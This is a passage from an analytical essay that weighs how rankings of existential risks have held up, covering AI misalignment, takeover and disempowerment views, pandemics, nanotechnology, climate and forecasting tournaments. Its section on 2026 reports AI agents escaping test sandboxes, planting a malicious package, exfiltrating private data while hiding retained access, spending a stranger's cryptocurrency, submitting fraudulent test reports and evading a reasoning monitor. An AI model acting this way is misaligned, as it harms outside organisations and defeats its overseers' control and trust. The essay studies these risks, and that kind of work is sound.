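| Nordhaus: rising share for capital | Labour's share is 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes, but the fall began long before modern AI |
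| Nordhaus: accelerating wages | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in a year | No |
| Nordhaus: rising spending on computing | Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year | Apparently, though one company is weak evidence |

AI therefore more or less passes the economists' test for a general-purpose technology, but its present effects do not pass Karnofsky's. Current trends may or may not change that. Someone who measured productivity in Britain in 1800 would probably have missed the industrial revolution, because output per head grew by less than 1% a year in its first decades. Factories also took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Productivity statistics would be weak both early in a transformation and if none were coming, so weak statistics should change opinion only slightly either way. Evidence that agents could handle tasks they now fail at, such as designing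 a good experiment, would be more informative than another quarter of productivity data.

### Transformation and catastrophe can come apart

Electricity transformed society without threatening to end it. Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, but while they changed warfare and diplomacy, they had little effect on daily work or economic growth. A specialised AI model that helped people design viruses could be just as dangerous without measurably affecting productivity.

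Economic transformation and misuse also require different levels of reliability. A company can't use an agent that ruins one set of accounts in five, but an attacker who succeeds only one time in five, and can try ten times without being caught, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes are therefore good evidence against an imminent economic transformation but much weaker evidence against misuse. They are stronger evidence against a takeover by an AI system acting alone than against misuse, because a system that has to hide its intentions for months may be discovered after a single mistake.

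### Four views of the threat

People who agree on all the evidence so far can still disagree about what kind of threat AI is.

One view is that misalignment is a separate hazard, which would exist even if every user had good intentions. Developers train systems to score well on what they can measure, which is not quite what they want. A capable system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to avoid correction and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. People have dealt with faulty machines by noticing the fault and switching them off, but this fails once the machine can anticipate it. The threat would remain even if the world got rid of all its nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses, because the system could look for another method.

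Supporters of this classification expect AI research by AI to make the problem urgent. Better systems would speed up research, which would produce still better systems, and safety work might not keep pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that systems produced by such a loop could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, now expects the loop to take off in 2027.

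These warnings are less independent than they appear. Mother Jones describes a small circle of people who know one another well, most of whom still think extreme risks are years away, not months. But the concern is no longer confined to critics of the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, adds that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company's chief scientist has professional reasons to believe his technology is powerful, but fewer reasons to announce that nobody can control it.

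The case for classifying advanced AI as a risk multiplier starts from threats that already have a known way of killing people. For example, a shortage of people with both the will and the skill has probably held back biological attacks. Suppose that one person in 10 million would release a deadly virus, which makes 800 people worldwide, and that one person in 100,000 could make one. If will and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI raises the share who could make one to one in a hundred, the expected number rises to eight, even if nobody's intentions change and no AI system disobeys anyone.

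AI can also multiply defences. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh applied one formula to both superintelligence and bioterrorism, in which the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capabilities and falls with the stock of defences. A model with knowledge of viruses adds to both stocks, since it can help design vaccines as well as pathogens. The multiplier could therefore be less than one for some threats, meaning that AI reduces them, and it is likely to be highest where attacks work faster than defences can. Part of the World Economic Forum's 2026 report takes a similar approach, listing "technological acceleration" and climate change among four structural forces that shape other risks.

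Anyone who sees advanced AI only as a multiplier of other threats should expect most of the danger to disappear if governments secured laboratories, computer networks and nuclear arsenals. Someone worried about misalignment should expect much of the danger to remain even then.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption, each survivable by itself, gradually weaken the institutions that keep a society going. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived leads to an irreversible collapse.

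Erosion can greatly increase the risk of collapse without making shocks more common. Suppose that a serious shock, such as a war or a financial crisis, has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and that society has a 1% chance of collapsing when it does. The yearly risk of collapse is then 0.05%. If erosion raises the chance of collapse after a shock to 20%, the yearly risk becomes 1%. People investigating the collapse afterwards would probably blame the shock rather than the erosion.

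*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process with a clearer cause. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, these institutions can prosper while ignoring people, even if no AI system rebels. Roubini's argument about lost jobs covers only inequality, but this paper also covers the loss of political power. Labour's record low share of income is consistent with this process, but the share was already falling for other reasons before modern AI existed.

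The weakness of the accumulative view is that it is hard to refute, because almost any bad news can count as more erosion. Societies have absorbed printing, television and the internet, each of which alarmed people at the time. Kasirzadeh's account would be easier to test if researchers could say in advance which measurements of trust or infrastructure failures would show that resilience was falling.

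In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may change society as much as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of it and that its effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting them. Adoption is slow, they argue, because organisations have to change how they work and because safety matters most in the areas where AI could do most harm. They expect that a system that fails at small jobs won't be given larger ones. They also expect society to learn from each stage before it reaches the next, and much human work to become supervising machines.

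They also deny that intelligence by itself gives a system power over the world, and they prefer to strengthen defences at the points an attack would target. For example, they would rely on email filters and trained staff to stop AI-written phishing, because a request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing. The results of 2026 partly support them. The gap between models' test scores and their performance on real work, and the slow response of productivity, are roughly what they predicted. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the models' poor results on open-ended tasks.

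Their argument is less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's researchers already get 3.1 days of work from agents for each day of their own. That didn't depend on hospitals or banks changing their procedures. If a system became dangerous while it was helping to build its successor, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. Agents have also broken out of test environments, which weakens the assumption that developers keep untrustworthy systems confined to small jobs.

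The four views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. AI could multiply the risk of pandemics now, erode institutions over twenty years and become a separate hazard only if systems grow much more capable. The main conflict is between the first and last views, mostly over whether people will get enough warning to correct their mistakes.

### Many problems at once

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, doesn't fit any of the four views. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Misaligned AI would be only one of the resulting challenges, which also include new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, competition for resources in space, and the question of what people owe to digital minds.

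The danger comes from the speed of events, because people still take as long as before to make decisions. If events had moved ten times as fast in the last century, the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests would have lasted about five months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. If a government faces ten such challenges and has a 95% chance of handling each one correctly, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. If haste reduces its chance on each challenge to 85%, its chance of getting all ten right falls to about 20%.

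A list of separate threats is a poor guide, since each one looks manageable alone and the trouble comes from their arriving together. Solving alignment would also not be enough, because people would still have to settle who may give orders to a perfectly obedient AI. But the argument depends on research speeding up about tenfold, and METR estimated a twofold speedup at one leading company.

### Where to file a pandemic that AI made possible

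A ranking with separate entries for AI and pandemics has to put every disaster somewhere, and the four views lead to different filing rules. Suppose that the chances of catastrophe this century are as follows, and that they are small enough to add:

| Route | Chance |
|---|---|
| People release an engineered virus that they could have made without AI | 1% |
| People release a virus that they could not have made without AI | 1.5% |
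| A misaligned AI system releases a virus | 0.5% |
| A misaligned AI system causes a catastrophe in some other way | 1% |

The total is 4% under any rule, but the order of the two threats is not fixed:

| Filing rule | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 3% | 1% |
| By who intends the harm | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| By whether it would have happened without AI | 1% | 3% |

A health ministry would use the first rule, because its hospitals must treat the patients no matter who made the virus. The second suits someone who sees AI as a separate hazard only when it acts on its own. The third attributes to AI every harm it makes possible, including harm people do with it.

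One way to settle the ranking is to ask how much the total risk would fall if each threat were removed. Removing either AI or engineered viruses lowers the total by 3 points, so the two tie. This assumes that a misaligned system without a virus would not use another weapon. If it would, removing viruses lowers the total by only 2.5 points, and AI ranks first.

Even that comparison is of limited use, because nobody can abolish either threat. People can only choose among measures, and one measure can reduce the risk under more than one entry. Suppose that checks on orders for synthetic DNA would stop half of all releases by people, with or without AI's help, and so remove 1.25 points of risk. Training models to refuse dangerous requests might stop half of the releases that need AI, and alignment research might halve the risk from both misalignment routes. Each of those would remove 0.75 points.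 DNA checks therefore come first under every filing rule, provided that the measures cost the same. The reductions can't be added together, because the checks and the refusals would stop some of the same releases. If they work independently, the two together would remove about 1.6 points instead of 2.

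## How the rankings have fared against later events

Some of these rankings are more than twenty years old, so readers can compare them with later events. The fact that humanity has survived is almost useless for judging their accuracy.

Suppose one author puts the risk of extinction at 5% a century and another puts it at 0.5%, and that both spread the risk evenly over time. Their chances of surviving twenty years are:

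0.95^0.2 = 99.0%

0.995^0.2 = 99.9%

The optimist and the pessimist both expected survival, so survival favours the optimist by a factor of only 1.009. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist a 50.2% chance of being right. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 years of survival to favour the optimist by ten to one. The evidence is weaker still for AI, because surviving the years before anyone builds a dangerous system is little evidence of surviving the years after. Also, if humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be alive to record it.

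A much longer record can help estimate risk. *Exaggerating the risks* quotes Ord's argument that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to exceed 0.1% a century. Our species is at least roughly 2,000 centuries old. If the risk were 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 500 million. At 0.1% the chance is about 14%, so the argument also needs the record of other species.

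Technologies that are a few years or decades old have no long record, but later events can test short-run forecasts and the premises behind the rankings, such as how soon a technology would arrive or how well governments had prepared for a threat.

### Nanotechnology and particle accelerators

Molecular nanotechnology has fallen further in the rankings than any other threat. Bostrom ranked its misuse first among sudden extinction threats in 2002, and participants in the 2008 Oxford survey rated nanotechnology weapons level with AI. In its 2021 report, the Global Challenges Foundation gave AI its own chapter but moved nanotechnology to a supplement. Ben Snodin, the Oxford researcher who wrote the nanotechnology entry, thought the technology's transformative effects were probably "at least decades away, if they ever materialise". The RAND assessment for Congress did not include nanotechnology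 among its six threats.

Joy expected molecular electronics to arrive in time to provide the computing power for intelligent robots, but the AI systems of the 2020s run on silicon chips. Nobody has built a self-copying molecular machine, so Bostrom's claim that such machines would be easier to make than to defend against remains untested. Snodin still took the dangers seriously. He described tiny surveillance drones that could make a dictatorship permanent, and a world where people could make weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs from household materials.

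A single probability of catastrophe does not separate how likely a technology is to arrive from how dangerous it would be. Suppose someone gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 5%. If the chance of arrival falls to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.5%, although the technology would be just as dangerous if it arrived.

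Particle accelerators have caused no harm. The Large Hadron Collider was restarting when Wagner and Weitzman published their comparison in 2015, and it has since run for years without producing a strangelet. That outcome adds little to what physicists had already inferred from the Moon's survival under cosmic rays. Even the highest upper limit on the risk that Wagner and Weitzman reported, 0.002%, implied a 99.998% chance of safe operation.

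In 2004, Posner analyzed the strangelet danger but set superintelligent machines aside because he expected them to require decades of scientific advance. No machine has attacked or enslaved humanity in the 22 years since, so his forecast has held to date. But it was a poor reason to leave AI out, because research on how to control such machines might also take decades.

### Covid-19 and an unsettled bet

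Covid-19 was a much better test, because pandemics of that size are common enough to allow real predictions. Smil had called an influenza pandemic almost certain within fifty years. A pandemic came about twelve years after his book, but a coronavirus caused it. British planners had also prepared mainly for influenza, and their focus on it had worse consequences than Smil's.

Posner judged natural pandemics too small to count, which looks like a mistake even by his own reasoning. The two-kilometre asteroid he analysed would kill 1.5 billion people and has a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking each year, an average of 6,000 deaths a year. If a pandemic kills 25 million people once a century, the average is 250,000 deaths a year, about forty times as many, so the asteroid ranks higher only by the size of a single disaster.

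Wagner and Weitzman had a mixed record on pandemics. They thought that much was already being done, and that the extra effort needed would probably cost only a small fraction of national income. The low cost is still plausible, especially compared with the 4% of GDP that the United States gave up in response to Covid-19. But they were too confident in existing efforts, since many rich countries ran short of protective equipment and tests. They also wrote that only asteroids and climate change had a history showing how enormous the problem could be. That overlooked the influenza of 1918–1920, the closest precedent for the pandemic that came five years after they wrote.

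The Covid-19 pandemic provides far less evidence about extinction. It killed about 0.3% of the world's people, a thirtieth of the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The Global Challenges Foundation noted that the virus spread very easily but had a low death rate compared with MERS, another coronavirus, which killed 34% of known patients. The high estimates for engineered pathogens depend on someone combining easy spread with a high death rate, and the pandemic doesn't show how likely that is.

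It did come close to settling a well-known bet. In 2017 the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wagered $400 on Rees's prediction that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror", starting by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Pinker based his case on past incidents. A cult in Oregon had made 751 people ill without killing anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five people, and a leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory had killed 66. He also thought that very few people wanted to cause senseless destruction, because otherwise there would be many more bombings and shootings.

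Covid-19 easily reached a million casualties before the deadline of Rees's wager with Steven Pinker. UnHerd, an online magazine, explained in 2021 that nobody could name a winner without knowing whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed to people from an animal. Rees returned to the wager that June, four years after making it, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay but thought this would be the wrong result.

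The dispute also affects Pinker's method. His record stands if the virus came from an animal, but if it came from a laboratory, the death toll of the worst accident in his record rises from 66 to many millions, and anyone who estimates the risk from past accidents has to redo the estimate. Forecasters therefore can't always rely on a count of past disasters, because they may agree that a disaster happened and how many people it killed but disagree about its cause.

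Neither result would show whose 2017 estimate was better. Rees would probably have lost even if the true chance of such an event had been 10%, and a 10% chance of a million casualties would have justified large precautions.

### Climate change and nuclear war

Wagner and Weitzman ranked climate change first largely because they saw a 10% chance that eventual warming would exceed 6°C. Nobody can check that estimate yet, because warming on that scale would take a century or more. But scientists have since narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C, which led Ord to lower his own estimate.

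The narrower range makes 6°C less likely, though perhaps by less than people assume. If carbon dioxide settles at two and a half times its pre-industrial level, eventual warming is about 1.32 times the climate sensitivity, so a sensitivity above about 4.5°C would push warming past 6°C. The estimated chance of a sensitivity that high used to be about one in six and may now be about one in ten. If carbon dioxide only doubles, the sensitivity has to exceed 6°C, which is much less likely. The chance of 6°C therefore depends heavily on future emissions as well as on the climate's sensitivity.

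In the RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%. Wagner and Weitzman's figure of 10% now looks too high, even though the two may not be strictly comparable because theirs counted warming over any length of time.

Scientists have become less worried that warming will be extreme, but more confident that it will be serious, because the lower end of the range rose by a full degree. Climate change should therefore move down a list of threats to civilisation's survival, but stay where it was or rise on a list of threats that will almost certainly cause great damage.

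The risk from nuclear war has also moved in two directions. Bostrom feared in 2002 that new arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, the total instead fell from 68,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 14,000 in 2021, which should lower the toll of the worst possible war. But Kennette Benedict, who wrote about nuclear governance for the foundation's report, thought new weapons and looser doctrines had made nuclear use more likely than at any time since the 1950s.

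Eight decades without nuclear war are more informative than twenty years without extinction, because estimates of the yearly risk are higher for nuclear war. If that risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1945 would have been about 44%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would have been about 92%. The record is therefore about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is some evidence for that figure but not conclusive.

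### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament made predictions on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The percentages are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

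| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the four ratios between their forecasts would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that exaggerates the evidence, because all four results depend on the rapid improvement of language models and are closer to one independent result than to four.

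Superforecasters made the same error in an exercise that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their forecasts, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did better than either group.

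These results do not necessarily favour the specialists on AI risk as well, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts had overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters had. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

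Experts may therefore tend to expect fast progress in whatever field they study, which makes their forecasts more accurate in fast-moving fields and less accurate in slow ones. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than assuming that the trend would continue.

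The Institute found that accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to people's views of the risks by 2100. This makes sense because the AI questions concern what AI can do, while much of the disagreement about extinction concerns what would follow. Even if AI's capabilities had completely surprised the superforecasters, most of the gap between their extinction forecasts and those of the AI specialists would have remained. When superforecasters supposed that AI could replace all human labour by 2070, their median for extinction was 1%. The AI specialists' final tournament median, which did not depend on that assumption, was 3%.

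Some questions due in 2030 are more relevant. One is whether the philosopher Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The answer will depend partly on how he uses the term.

### The events of 2026

In the World Economic Forum's autumn 2025 survey, AI ranked 30th of 33 risks by severity over two years and fifth over ten. The first well-documented cases of AI agents breaking into outside organisations without permission came the following year.

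In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on a public software repository and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

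Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with changed evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, reading the evidence to justify carrying on. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, hidden what they did or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

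OpenAI has disclosed four more incidents. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported in October that the company had labelled two of them "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose them. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) put the total at 19, most of them from May or June. In one critical case, a model meant to look for public information entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data, kept its access after its changes had been reversed, and did not tell the evaluators what it had done. In the other, a model bypassed a government website's controls and took 24 years of data on hospital beds.

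In another case on the list, a model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoning that the money was probably abandoned and that someone would steal it anyway. On 6 October, a model assigned to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of test results. After a separate breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI restricted internet access, isolated its test environments more strictly and spent more on monitoring its models' written reasoning.

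People were also using AI in cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned on 24 November of a clear increase since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models. The agency said that the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness, that defenders could easily detect them for now, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

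This outcome matches an official forecast. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known weaknesses and increase the number of attacks on systems without current security fixes. The forecast did better than most about AI, probably because it was a modest prediction about an existing problem.

None of these events came close to being a global catastrophe. The Forum's respondents were scoring worldwide severity over two years, and more than a year of that period remains, so a low rank for AI could still prove correct. Their answers also look more accurate when the whole list is considered, because they ranked cyber insecurity sixth over two years, and an AI-assisted break-in belongs under that entry as much as under AI.

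The events do contradict one of the Forum's explanations for AI's low rank, that its harms still seemed fairly distant. Those incidents can't explain why AXA's experts ranked AI first, because the experts answered in May and June 2026, before Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July.

The incidents also support part of the case for treating misalignment as a separate hazard. They show that a capable system can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary task, and that its developer may not notice for months. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring methods would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

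These reports provide much less support for the rest of the case. Vermeer's team at RAND listed four conditions for AI to cause extinction, starting with a system that adopts extinction as an objective, and no model in these reports pursued a goal on that scale. An agent that keeps its access to a database without mentioning it has shown, at most, a small version of the behaviour people fear. Developers may also learn from these failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

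### Hindsight

Joy, Bostrom and the Oxford participants rated nanotechnology at least as highly as AI, so their rankings do not show that they foresaw the rise of AI in particular. The 2008 Oxford medians for the two were equal, and a funder who followed them might have divided a budget equally between the two.

Anyone who names enough future technologies will probably be right about one. Suppose an author lists ten, each with a 10% chance of advancing quickly within twenty years. The chance that at least one does is about 65%, even if the author knows nothing special about any of them. The early lists contained only a handful of new technologies, so including AI deserves more credit than one correct guess out of ten, but less than naming AI alone would have.

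A false alarm about nanotechnology also doesn't make the lists useless. A 5% estimate already implies that the disaster probably won't happen, and preparing for an unlikely disaster can be worthwhile even if it never happens. The fair criticism is that the lists gave readers little help in choosing between two unproven technologies, because their authors could not tell which would arrive first.

Wagner and Weitzman called a robot takeover very unlikely, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that their probability was wrong. Their estimate did not rule out more capable AI or an agent breaking into a company. However, failures on a smaller scale have now happened, which weakens their reason for ignoring the subject.

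### Which criteria aged best

Measurable progress has been the most useful guide. By the early 2020s, AI systems existed and anyone could follow their scores from year to year, while molecular machines still existed only as designs. This test would have helped little in 2002, when neither technology's progress clearly pointed to danger. It also applies only to what a technology can do, so fast progress on mathematics problems is a reason to examine AI more closely but does not show how many people it might kill.

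Wagner and Weitzman ranked climate change first based on the gap between existing and necessary effort. That measure would also have been a good guide to pandemics if they had applied it more carefully. Using it doesn't require predicting when a disaster will come. A government could have counted its masks and tests in 2015 without knowing anything about the next virus.

Wagner and Weitzman also compared experts' level of worry with the public's, a criterion that has attracted less attention. They thought it significant that leading climate scientists were more worried than the public about climate change, while leading biotechnologists were less worried than the public about modified crops. They did not apply this test to robots. The result for AI would be unclear, since surveys disagree about whether specialists or the public worry more. The concern that Williams and others raised about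 who chooses to become a specialist also applies to this criterion.

Joy's test of whether a technology requires only knowledge has held up better than his test of whether it can copy itself. Cheap open models and ready-made attack software have given many people capable tools, much as he feared, although building the best models still takes enormous data centres. The self-replicating machines that worried him most have not appeared.

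### Historical precedent as a guide

Precedent worked well for familiar threats but badly for new ones. The influenza of 1918 gave people good reason to expect another pandemic, and the geological record remains the best guide to eruptions and asteroid impacts. But the Global Challenges Foundation observed that nuclear weapons and climate change, two of the greatest threats today, were unknown a century ago. A ranking from 1920 limited to threats with a precedent would have missed both.

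Predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur, which can make precedent look more reliable than it is. A forecaster who predicts no catastrophe every year may be right 99 times out of 100, but that record would not help anyone prepare for the remaining year. On AI benchmarks, where people most needed a warning, predicting no change would have failed completely.

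An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of what a lack of precedent can support. If something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1 / (n + 2)

Pinker could point to about 72 years after the Second World War without a biological attack or accident on the scale of the bet. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 74 for the following year and about 5% for the four years from 2017 to 2020. His argument therefore justified betting against Rees but not treating the danger as negligible. For a takeover by advanced AI, there were no such years to count in 2015, because no system capable of one had ever existed. The rule then gives 50%, which is absurd and shows only that precedent could not be used to estimate the risk.

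The incidents of 2026 have begun to provide a record, but it is hard to derive a probability from it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one per 120 million. In its first search, of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, it found three, or one per 47,000. When researchers recreated the conditions of the worst incident, Mythos 5 did serious harm in roughly four out of five runs. All three rates are correct, but the highest is about 100 million times the lowest. To predict the next incident from them, a forecaster would have to know how often an AI system will be in a situation like the one the researchers recreated, and with what access to the outside world.
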